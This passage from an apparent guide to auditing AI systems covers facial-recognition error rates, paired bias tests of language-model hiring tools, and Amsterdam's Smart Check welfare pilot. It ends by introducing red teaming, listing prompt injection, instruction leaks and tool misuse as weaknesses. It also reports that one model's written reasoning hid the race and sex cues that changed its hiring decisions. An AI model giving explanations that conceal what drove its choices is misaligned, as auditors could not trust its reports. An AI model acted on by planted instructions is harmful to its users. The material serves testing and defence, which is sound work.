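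Essex Police's earlier evidence was weaker. The force had said it would set the threshold at "0.6 or above" to equalise false positives, but the campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this number came from NPL's test of another vendor's algorithm. The force's equality assessment (Essex Police, 2026) also listed NIST results from July 2022 that the supplier had provided, and an ISO 42001 accreditation, which doesn't cover error rates.

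Essex paused its deployments in August 2025 and resumed them in April 2026. Corsight later announced that the cameras had scanned 353,000 faces and produced 173 alerts, 57 arrests and no false matches, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. These figures are useful evidence on false alerts, though 30 of the alerts led to no intervention, and officers may not have confirmed who those people were. The figures don't show how many wanted people the cameras missed, which only a test with known participants can measure.

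### Poor images and human reviewers

NPL's volunteers faced the camera in most of the still photographs, and the photographers retook blurred shots. The volunteers' eyes were about 200 pixels apart in the final images, which is far more detail than many CCTV stills provide. NPL reported separate results for only three broad ethnic groups. It did not report separately on the 24 volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity, and its results for the Asian group would not show a difference between, say, Indian and Bangladeshi people.

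NPL also left out the officers who review candidates, although the Home Office and police chiefs rely on them to prevent harm. Their task is hard because the software has already picked out the strangers who look most like the suspect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US after false matches, as of March 2026. In one case, police held a woman for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although footage showed that the suspect wasn't pregnant.

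The inspection the Home Office had requested found similar weaknesses in Britain. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account of the inspectorate's November report. Some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead, and some acted on a match without checking it enough. In a few cases, relying too heavily on a match led to inappropriate action. Users had also submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. The inspectors reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

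CaraComp reports that the inspectorate counted 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. That left officers with over 200,000 candidate lists to review. A force could measure how well officers review these lists by mixing searches with known answers into their normal work and counting the false candidates they accept from each group.

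The Home Office plans an independent watchdog for police use of the technology. It announced the plan in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), a week before the inspectors reported.

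## Testing language-model applications by changing one detail

An employer can't tell from a low impact ratio alone whether the tool treated two groups differently or the applicants themselves differed. In a paired test, also called a counterfactual test, the tester rules out the second explanation by submitting the same application twice, changing only a name, a pronoun or another marker of group. The tester repeats this with many applications and compares the outcomes.

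Economists developed the method to test human recruiters. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) summarises two of the best-known experiments. In the first, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious applications to employers in Boston and Chicago. Applications with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. A later experiment sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points within the same employer. Software is much easier to test this way because a language model that starts each request afresh has no record of the first version, while a recruiter might notice the same application arriving under two names.

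### Telling a real difference from chance

Suppose a tester submits 1,000 applications to a screening tool, each once under a man's name and once under a woman's.

| Decision on the pair | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both versions advanced | 380 |
| Only the man's version advanced | 38 |
| Only the woman's version advanced | 22 |
| Neither version advanced | 560 |

The tool advances 41.8% of the men and 40.2% of the women, a gap of 1.6 points. Only the 60 split pairs contribute to that gap. If the name made no difference, each split pair would be as likely to favour the woman as the man, like the toss of a coin. Sixty tosses come out at least as uneven as 38 to 22 slightly more than 5% of the time, so this result just misses the usual standard for statistical significance. McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues use, turns the two counts of split pairs, *b* and *c*, into one number:

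(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

When the name has no effect, this number exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. Here it is 15² / 60 = 3.75. With 4,000 applications and the same proportions, the counts would be 152 and 88, and the result would be 16.5. If the name had no effect, a result at least that large would occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tests.

A tester can estimate beforehand how many pairs to run. If *d* is the expected share of split pairs and *g* is the smallest gap worth finding, then about 7.8 × *d* / *g*² pairs give an 80% chance of detecting it. If 6% of pairs split, detecting a gap of 1.6 percentage points takes about 1,800 pairs, and detecting a gap of half a point takes about 19,000. To detect the 1.6-point gap by comparing separate groups of real applicants, the tester would need nearly 15,000 people in each group.

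Many language models give different answers to identical requests, so split pairs are not in themselves evidence of bias. If the tester submitted the 1,000 applications twice under the same name and 55 decisions changed, most of the 60 splits in the table would be ordinary variation. Only the imbalance between 38 and 22 would be evidence of bias.

This variation can be large in current models. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, had four models score 572 unaltered CVs from 0 to 100, seven times each. In a typical run, 30% of the candidates who belonged on GPT-6 Luna's top-five shortlists were left off, as were 18% of those who belonged on GPT-6.1 Sol's. Adding a name or a stated sex, ethnicity or origin to a CV pushed out 25% to 50% of Luna's shortlisted candidates and 4% to 15% of Sol's, about as many as a rerun or fewer. The rerun figures overstate the noise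 in this comparison, because a rerun rescores every candidate and an edit rescores only one.

Variation between runs also affects which gaps a test can detect. Stating that a candidate was female rather than male raised the average score by 0.33 points on Luna and by 0.12 points on JEV, a "decision model" that returns probabilities for fixed options instead of writing text. Only JEV's smaller gap was statistically significant. Scores for the same CV had a standard deviation between runs of 4.1 points on Luna and 0.5 on JEV. With one run of each version of a CV, that variation alone gives Luna's average gap a standard error of about 0.24 points, so the test could easily miss a real effect of a third of a point. Running each version four times would halve that standard error.

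A model that always gives the same answer to the same input can still be sensitive to small edits. The decision model Laya never varied between runs, but adding almost any line about a candidate, regardless of which group it mentioned, made the model drop 12% to 24% of the candidates it had shortlisted. A tester therefore needs a control edit unrelated to group, such as a formatting change.

Comparing several groups at once can also make a model look biased when it isn't. The gap between the highest and lowest of six random scores is on average 2.25 times the gap between two, so six groups will seem to differ more than two identical runs do, even if the model ignores names. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *AgentFairBench* that they made this mistake in an early draft, where they interpreted a ratio of about 2.4 as substantial bias. Comparing the spread across six groups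 with the spread across six identical runs avoids the problem.

### Names, outputs and instructions

A name works as a marker only if the model associates it with the intended group. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups. They used hundreds of names per group so that no single name could determine the result, and added pronouns, affiliations and descriptive words. In a check on some of the full profiles, four models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time. They recognised the Native American versions 48% of the time and the White ones only 8%, mostly answering that they couldn't tell. A difference in how a model treats "White" and "Black" versions may therefore reflect whether it can identify the candidate's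 ethnicity at all. Names also suggest social class, and Morla and colleagues found that models' guesses about class followed their guesses about race.

Other markers of the same group can give different results. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. They signalled that the user was Black or White by a first name, dialect, earlier conversation or a plain statement. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals gave clearly opposite results. A tester relying on one signal would have disagreed with the majority about who was favoured in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. Three lists of names gave almost identical results, so choosing to use names matters more than choosing which list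 to use.

Measured bias can also depend on whether a model compares people or scores each one separately, so a buyer should test the form of output that the product uses. In Rozado (2026), *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, 22 models each chose between two CVs for a job, then chose again with the man's and woman's names swapped. They picked the woman in 56.9% of 30,690 usable answers. When the models scored each CV separately, the women's advantage was negligible. In the paired choices, the models also picked the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time, so a tester who always listed the woman second would probably have reported a preference for men. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises a preregistered test by Vohra and Ravikiran that covered hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the test's 36 planned comparisons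 between names remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, and switching between rating and ranking had effects about as large as those of the names.

Some products write a summary for the recruiter instead of giving a score. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) compared nearly one million such summaries and found that names mainly affected the evaluative wording, not the facts. A test of scores alone would miss this effect.

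Adding details or instructions to a prompt can create a gap between groups that a simpler test doesn't find. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told models not to discriminate and found gaps of less than about 2 percentage points in interview rates between Black and White candidates. They then added the employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in favour of Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 points for Mistral Small, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Deleting the diversity-related phrases from Meta's description made little difference.

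The models' explanations did not reveal this. On 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or sex changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either, so an auditor who read only the explanations would have found nothing wrong.

### Which group benefits

Gao and colleagues asked 14 models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, whether to advance candidates to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a Black name and the other a White name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, advanced just the White candidate in 953 pairs and just the Black candidate in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, although two of those results would not remain significant after correcting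 for testing 14 models. The other four showed no clear difference.

The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while 10 of the 12 later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first reversed the old bias and then reduced it. That is plausible, but only one of the models tested dates from before the reversal.

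Keita and colleagues found the opposite for sex when they asked for a salary estimate instead of a decision. Five mostly older models, each playing an ordinary recruiter and a senior one, gave the male versions estimates 1.0% to 2.8% higher on average. But the versions also differed in wording. The men's might say "decisive" where the women's said "empathetic", as real references often do. To separate the two effects, the researchers took 300 résumés and combined each sex's name, title and pronouns with both kinds of wording, using the four models still available. The masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role, while a man's name, title and pronouns raised it in four.

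This explains part of the disagreement. GPT-4o-mini favoured women in Rozado's head-to-head choices and men in the salary estimates, but in the crossed test only the wording had a significant effect on its estimates. For Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek, a man's name alone raised the estimate in at least one role. But those models were estimating salaries rather than choosing between candidates, and a salary estimate may reproduce the pay gap between men and women even if the same model would pick the woman for an interview.

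*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) used 400 first names in ten groups and found little or no average bias when models had a clear job description to match against.

These studies tested models with instructions the researchers wrote, not finished hiring products. Since adding a few paragraphs about the employer can produce a gap of 11 points, a buyer learns more by running pairs through the product with the buyer's own job advertisements and settings. The buyer may have to build this test because, according to *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), common fairness toolkits assume labelled data from a real population and don't generate paired applications or support comparing them.

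### Everyday decisions and what people want reviewed

Most such tests concern hiring, lending or medicine. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) looked instead at everyday decisions people might leave to an AI agent, a program that acts on a user's behalf. They started with the 465 activities in the American Time Use Survey, which records how Americans spend their days. They removed unsuitable entries and paired each of the remaining 268 with race, gender identity and political ideology, making 804 pairings.

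For each pairing, GPT-5.4 wrote a scenario with two reasonable options, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The model then played 20 invented people from each group, and the researchers compared the groups' choices. They kept 506 cases in which the choices differed significantly, covering all 17 of the survey's categories.

The differences often followed stereotypes. Only 25% of "very conservative" characters completed the census online, while everyone in the other political groups did. Every non-binary character at one event made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one. Across 20 scenarios, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels, such as an online booking system, 40% of the time, compared with 57% for White, Black and Asian characters. In nearly half the cases, all 20 members of at least one group made the same choice.

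The count of 506 doesn't show how common such bias is, because the researchers discarded scenarios with small differences and had the model write new ones up to three times. They also didn't adjust their statistics for the extra attempts. Chance is still unlikely to explain most of the cases, because Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max put the groups in the same order in over 92% of the 306 cases rerun. But the reruns used the same invented people, who differed in background and personality as well as group. Some of the stereotyping may be in those descriptions, which a strict paired test would have held constant.

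The researchers then showed pairs of cases to 500 US adults and asked which deserved review more. The cases people prioritised were mostly not those with the largest disparities. The size of the disparity correlated modestly with priority in cases about political ideology (0.26) and hardly at all in cases about race (0.04) or gender identity (0.06). The name-tag case ranked 276th of 306. People gave more weight to high stakes and to groups whose members all chose alike. The top-ranked case concerned socialising before a job interview.

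Individual judgements were also inconsistent. On repeated pairs, participants agreed 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance, although their combined choices separated some cases from the rest. Some participants dismissed a disparity because it matched what they believed about a group. In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off a siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this made women look scared, while another thought it was realistic. A public vote can draw attention to cases that experts overlook, but an auditor who tested only the cases with the most votes would miss some of the most widely accepted stereotypes.

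### What changing a name misses

Removing or swapping names leaves other clues in place. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino give the example of spoken languages, from which a model could infer ethnicity. A model could also infer it from a postcode. A tester can change one of these clues instead of the name, but this may also change something relevant to the job, such as the commute when the postcode changes.

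Karvonen and Marks added a college affiliation to anonymous résumés and found that models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Because the colleges might differ in prestige as well as in the race they suggest, the researchers tested the effect of race separately. They used a different set of examples to find the pattern in each model's internal calculations that distinguished Black from White people, then shifted that pattern to a neutral midpoint while the model evaluated the résumés. The gap shrank to below 2.5 points, which suggests that inferred race caused much of it. The method requires access to the model's internals, which buyers of hosted products normally don't have.

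Writing style is harder to isolate. When Tonneau and colleagues rewrote requests in African American English, the model OLMo 2 never identified the writer as Black, but its answers changed more than any other model's. A model can treat a group's way of writing differently without identifying the group. The researchers recommend testing several markers, reporting each separately, and checking what else each one changes, such as sentence length. *AI self preferencing in algorithmic hiring* explains that models also tend to prefer text they wrote themselves. Swapping the name on an application can't detect an advantage for applicants who used the same model as the employer, because the prose stays the same.

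Other effects appear only among real applicants, whose qualifications and histories differ. Suppose a tool deducts points for every career break. Changing the name on a CV doesn't change the score, so the tool passes a paired test, but it rejects a larger share of women than men if the women who apply are more likely to have taken breaks. The employer can find this by comparing selection rates for men and women, and then ask whether career breaks matter for the job.

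Conversely, a small preference for one sex may decide the outcome between two nearly equal finalists, as in Rozado's closely matched CVs, but barely affect selection rates in a pool where most applicants are clearly strong or clearly weak. Ul Haq and colleagues recommend that employers also audit the tool on their own applicants' data and repeat the tests after each model update. An employer needs a trial on live cases to learn how recruiters act on the tool's output.

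## Trying a system on live cases before launch: Amsterdam's welfare model

A pilot is a limited trial on live cases before full use. Amsterdam ran one in 2023 for Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. Journalists then re-examined the results with the city's help and explained their method in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Such openness is unusual, and *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that few independent evaluations exist of the AI systems that public bodies use in employment and welfare.

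Amsterdam built Smart Check itself, so the city was both developer and deployer. It had good reason to be careful after a national scandal over childcare benefits. The Dutch national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

### The model and the cases it learned from

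When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and sends it to investigators if it looks suspicious. Investigators can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant and visit their home, which may delay payments. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a story produced with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city wanted its Smart Check model to replace the caseworker's initial screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those investigations, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

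The model calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics of each application, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators. The designers chose a type of model whose scores people can trace back to individual characteristics. They left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes, but they knew the remaining characteristics could differ between groups.

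Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of these cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people. The training cases were therefore a poor sample of the applications the model would score. The labels were also uncertain, since the city admitted that staff could interpret the criteria differently. If staff had been too quick to find fault with applicants of one nationality, the model could have learned to do the same.

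### Four measures and two verdicts

The city first tried the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This trial resembled the silent test of the sepsis alert, and it revealed problems with the first version.

Lighthouse Reports published that version's error rates for applicants with and without Dutch nationality. Converted to counts per 1,000 applicants in each group, they look like this:

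| Per 1,000 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, worth investigating | 354 | 209 |
| Flagged, not worth investigating | 177 | 137 |
| Not flagged, worth investigating | 243 | 261 |
| Not flagged, not worth investigating | 226 | 393 |

About 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones were worth investigating, so this pool resembled the training data much more than it resembled ordinary practice. The counts give four measures of fairness.

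| Measure | What it divides | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | All flags by all applicants | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | Wrong flags by all flags | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | Wrong flags by all applicants | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags by applicants not worth investigating | 43.88% | 25.86% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by three of the four measures. The exception was the false discovery rate, which was higher for Dutch applicants because a larger share of their flags were wrong. The city could truthfully have announced that flags on non-Dutch applicants were more reliable, even though non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong were 1.7 times as likely to face an investigation as Dutch applicants who had also done nothing wrong.

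Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share, which spreads needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate because it considered that measure too narrowly focused on the model's efficiency.

Other choices of fairness measure are defensible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal miss rates may matter most for a screening test that only triggers a second look, and equal false positive rates for a decision to detain someone. Smart Check only triggered a second look, but that could include a home visit, so the city had good reason to worry about wrong flags. The first model missed 41% of the non-Dutch applications worth investigating and 56% of the Dutch ones.

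*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. One reason to doubt this measure is that the rate depends on who else is in the group. If another 500 Dutch people had sent in plainly correct applications and the model had flagged none of them, the Dutch false positive rate would have fallen from 26% to 13%, even though the model treated every original applicant the same way.

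By the city's own measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city had also run the same check on its caseworkers, which developers rarely do. The caseworkers had instead wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

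### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The conflict between these measures became well known through COMPAS, the US tool for scoring defendants' risk of reoffending. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined the scores of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. She confirmed that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for Black and White defendants at the usual thresholds, as the developer said. She also confirmed ProPublica's finding that the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. Both can be true because one equation connects them:

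false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [FDR / (1 − FDR)] × TPR

Here *p* is the group's base rate, FDR is its false discovery rate and TPR is its true positive rate. The equation is the formula for the council's benefit claims, rearranged. It follows from the definitions of the rates, so it holds for any yes-or-no tool.

If Smart Check had been equally reliable for both groups, with the same false discovery rate and the same share of cases caught, the last two terms would be identical. Only the first, which depends on the base rate, would differ. It is 1.48 with *p* at 60% and 0.89 with *p* at 47%, so the non-Dutch false positive rate would still have to be about 1.7 times the Dutch one. In Chouldechova's data, the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants, so some imbalance was unavoidable there too.

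Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that express a probability. They set three conditions:

- Among people with a given score, the same share of each group turns out to be positive cases, and that share matches the score.
- Positive cases receive the same average score in each group.
- Negative cases receive the same average score in each group.

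A method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. It can come close to meeting all three only if it predicts nearly perfectly or the base rates are nearly equal. The proof holds for any way of producing the scores, so it applies to caseworkers as much as to software.

Amsterdam's chosen measure, the false positive share, can also conflict with the false positive rate. If the city had brought the share to 15% in both groups, the rate would have been 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 28% for Dutch ones, because a smaller proportion of the non-Dutch applications in this pool were sound. In an ordinary stream of applications, where nearly everyone has done nothing wrong, these two measures almost coincide, but the conflict with the false discovery rate would remain.

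The proofs rule out equality on every measure at once, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it compares it to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. The base rates are also only as accurate as the labels used to calculate them. If Amsterdam's staff had judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, part of the difference between 60% and 47% would come from their judgments rather than from the applications.

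### Reweighting the training data

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if the bias remained. It tried reweighting, which makes some training cases count for more than others. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the standard formula:

weight = (group's share of all cases × label's share of all cases) / share of cases with both

Take 1,000 invented training cases, half from people with a Western nationality and half from people with a non-Western one.

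| | Worth investigating | Not worth investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Western | 300 cases, weight 0.83 | 200 cases, weight 1.25 |
| Western | 200 cases, weight 1.25 | 300 cases, weight 0.83 |

Staff had labelled 60% of the non-Western cases and 40% of the Western ones worth investigating. After weighting, each of the four combinations of nationality and label counts as 250 cases, so the data the model learns from no longer link nationality to the label. Amsterdam's weights raised and lowered the same combinations. The city corrected only for nationality, not for the other differences.

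On the earlier applications, reweighting made the false positive share almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants and made Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally likely to be wrongly flagged, as the city wanted. Men remained at a disadvantage. The gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially, as expected from the equation. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap also widened. The city did not notice, because its bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children.

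A simulation helps explain how such harms can go unnoticed. Ionescu and colleagues generated 3,000 artificial datasets with labels known to be correct, then trained models with and without reweighting. Reweighting did the most harm when a minority group had the higher base rate. The share of that group's positive cases the model missed rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. Roughly three-quarters of the apparent gain in fairness came from these worse results, and the rest came from better results for the other group. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so someone checking only accuracy would have missed the shift.

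They had medicine in mind, where a missed case means a patient who gets no help. A welfare applicant benefits from being missed, which instead harms the city and whoever is flagged in their place. Whether the shift is an improvement depends on whether the investigators' labels were accurate. If investigators had recorded too many faults among non-Western applicants, reweighting would have partly corrected their bias, but if the records were right, it made the model ignore a real difference. Nobody had established which was true in Amsterdam.

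The city was nevertheless confident by spring 2023. In its internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In its *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register, the city states that the model treats groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, and judges applications better than a staff member. The consultancy Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and its personal data commission had all approved the project.

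Criticism from the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, led the city to drop several variables from the model, including age. Even so, the council called for an end to the experiment in March 2022, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

### The live pilot

Unlike the dry run, a live pilot tests the working process around the model, including how many cases reach the investigators and what they do with them, but mistakes affect real people. In Amsterdam's pilot, one enforcement employee first checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and an employee of another department made the final decision.

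Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model in 2023 to find out whether it treated applicants without bias and whether it found faulty applications better than caseworkers did. The pilot ran from April to July according to the register, but from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports.

It failed on both counts. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Applicants with children were also more likely to be wrongly flagged. The number of investigations rose, although the aim had been to reduce it, and flagged applications were about as likely to be worth investigating as those chosen by caseworkers.

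According to the Pulitzer Center story on the pilot, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. But according to Lighthouse's description of its methods, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. If Lighthouse is right, the city had to compare the model with caseworkers' results from an earlier period, when the applications may have been different.

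A pilot can avoid this by randomly assigning half the applications to the model and half to caseworkers, then having the same investigators judge all the flags without knowing which came from the model. Investigators should also examine a random sample of the unflagged applications. Otherwise nobody looks closely at those applications, and the pilot cannot measure how many faulty ones the model misses.

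Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he had stopped the pilot. The register now lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry, last changed in September 2025, still contains the claims that the model is fairer and more effective than staff. A buyer who relied on the register would find these forecasts but not the pilot's results.

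### What could have caused the reversal

The mix of cases in the training data likely explains the rise in investigations. A model trained on a pool where half the cases are worth investigating gives scores that are too high in a pool where few are. Suppose 7% of ordinary applications are worth investigating, and that these look the same as the ones in the training data. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27. Moving from a pool with odds of 1 to one with odds of 0.07 to 0.93 multiplies this by 0.075, giving odds of about 0.096. An application at the threshold would have about a 9% chance of being worth investigating, rather than 56%. To flag only applications with at least a 56% chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

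The real pools surely differed in other ways, so 0.94 is only an illustration. But the pilot's excess false positives fit this explanation, and Lighthouse thinks the city could easily have fixed that part of the problem by raising the threshold.

The reversed bias is harder to explain. Reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality once the model was used on a new mix of applicants, but that can't be the whole explanation. The reweighted model still disadvantaged men on the earlier applications, then disadvantaged women in the pilot. The weights were the same in both tests, so the difference must come from something else, such as a change in the applicants, a change in how staff judged them, or chance.

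Staff judgement affects the results because a flag counts as false only when a member of staff decides that the application wasn't worth investigating. If staff more readily found fault with non-Dutch applicants and men, fewer flags on those groups would count as false, and the model would seem harder on Dutch applicants and women. That was also the pattern in the caseworkers' own decisions. The dry run is evidence that this isn't the full explanation, since staff judged those flags too and the first model showed the opposite pattern. The city could have tested for bias in staff judgements by asking two people to judge the same applications independently, with names and nationalities removed.

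Chance may account for some of the gap between men and women. In a hypothetical pilot with 800 men and 800 women, suppose the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a 22% difference. If the model treated the sexes alike, a difference at least that large would still occur about one time in six. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, the difference would again be 22%, but one at least that large would occur by chance only about one time in 30. The 22% figure alone doesn't show which example is closer to the actual pilot. A longer pilot would have given a firmer answer, but it would also have led to more needless investigations.

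### Checking the results without seeing the records

In January 2023, the journalists asked Amsterdam for the system's code, data and documents under public records law. The city handed over several versions of the model and its documentation. The journalists could enter an invented applicant and see the score, but to calculate error rates they needed records of what investigators had found about real applicants. European data protection law barred the city from sharing those records.

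To get round this, the journalists wrote the tests and sent the code to city officials, who ran it on the real records and returned only totals. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports says it knows of no earlier arrangement of this kind. The totals were tables of right and wrong outcomes for eight characteristics: sex, Dutch nationality, Western nationality, full-time and part-time parenthood, and being under 30, 40 or 50. They covered the training and test data, the dry run and the pilot, with the model before and after reweighting. Lighthouse published them with its code so others can repeat the calculations.

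This was enough to confirm the bias in the first model and the effect of reweighting, and to discover the problem with parents that the city had missed. But the journalists could not confirm that the totals were right, because they had to trust officials to run the code on the correct records and report the output honestly. They saw no sign of manipulation, and the results largely agreed with unpublished internal city reports.

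The city also had trouble reproducing its own work. Officials couldn't recreate the original split between training and test cases. The figures for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the conclusions were the same in substance. If a developer can't reproduce its own results, an outsider is unlikely to be able to verify them exactly. A developer can prevent this by saving the list of cases in each set and a fixed copy of the data when it first runs the test.

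Before the pilot, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model corrected for migration background could still discriminate against women with such a background. Tables for one characteristic at a time also can't show whether this happened. New York's hiring audits have to report results for combined groups for the same reason. The journalists' method could have produced a combined table too, provided each combination contained enough people.

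### Did the audit work?

One reading is that the audit worked. The city set out what it wanted from the model, tested the model against that, found that it fell short and stopped after about 1,600 applications. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and it suspended the model only after outside investigation. Amsterdam had hoped to save €2.4 million a year. It roughly estimated that it spent €500,000 on development and €35,000 on Deloitte's contract.

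Some people involved thought the city stopped the pilot too soon. Paul de Koning, who managed it, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the team, pointed out that ending the pilot meant returning to caseworkers whose decisions the city had also found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

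De Zwart draws the opposite lesson. He thinks the city used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend and still went ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He doubts that a government can legitimately use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do, and would rather it looked for people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Members of the Participation Council had distrusted the system from the start, though they agreed that the existing process also discriminated.

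The test results don't prove that such a system can never be fair enough, because they concern one model with unrepresentative training data and a threshold that was probably too low. The impossibility proofs don't show that caseworkers are fairer, either. But de Zwart mainly objects to profiling people at all, and better error rates would not address that objection. The decision to stop is easier to defend than either general conclusion, because the model was no better than caseworkers at finding faulty applications and so had little benefit to justify the harm of its wrong flags.

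The case for returning to caseworkers would be stronger if the city knew how biased they are. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 letter to the city council, announced a pilot that would add random checks to the ones staff start when something looks suspicious. Random checks show how often applications from people nobody suspected are faulty. The city could not learn this from the caseworkers' records or Smart Check's training data. If 3% of applications are faulty, 1,000 random checks would find about 30 and put the true rate between roughly 2% and 4%. That would be a sound basis for setting a threshold, but 30 cases are far too few to compare one nationality with another.

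## Testing for security flaws and testing the products sold to stop them

Checks on randomly chosen cases, like Amsterdam's, measure how often something goes wrong. A security test has to account for an attacker who chooses cases deliberately, needs only one that works, and can keep looking for it. Testers therefore play the attacker before an application goes into use, a practice called red teaming.

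### What a security test covers

Take an application that reviews contracts for a company's lawyers. It stores confidential documents, reads text that the other side wrote, and may be able to search files or send email. A security test looks for four kinds of weakness:

- ordinary software flaws, such as a login page that lets the wrong person in;
- leaks of data, in which the application reveals one client's documents to another, or its own hidden instructions to anyone;
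- misuse of connected tools, in which the application sends a file, makes a payment or runs a program without its user having asked;
- prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that the application reads.

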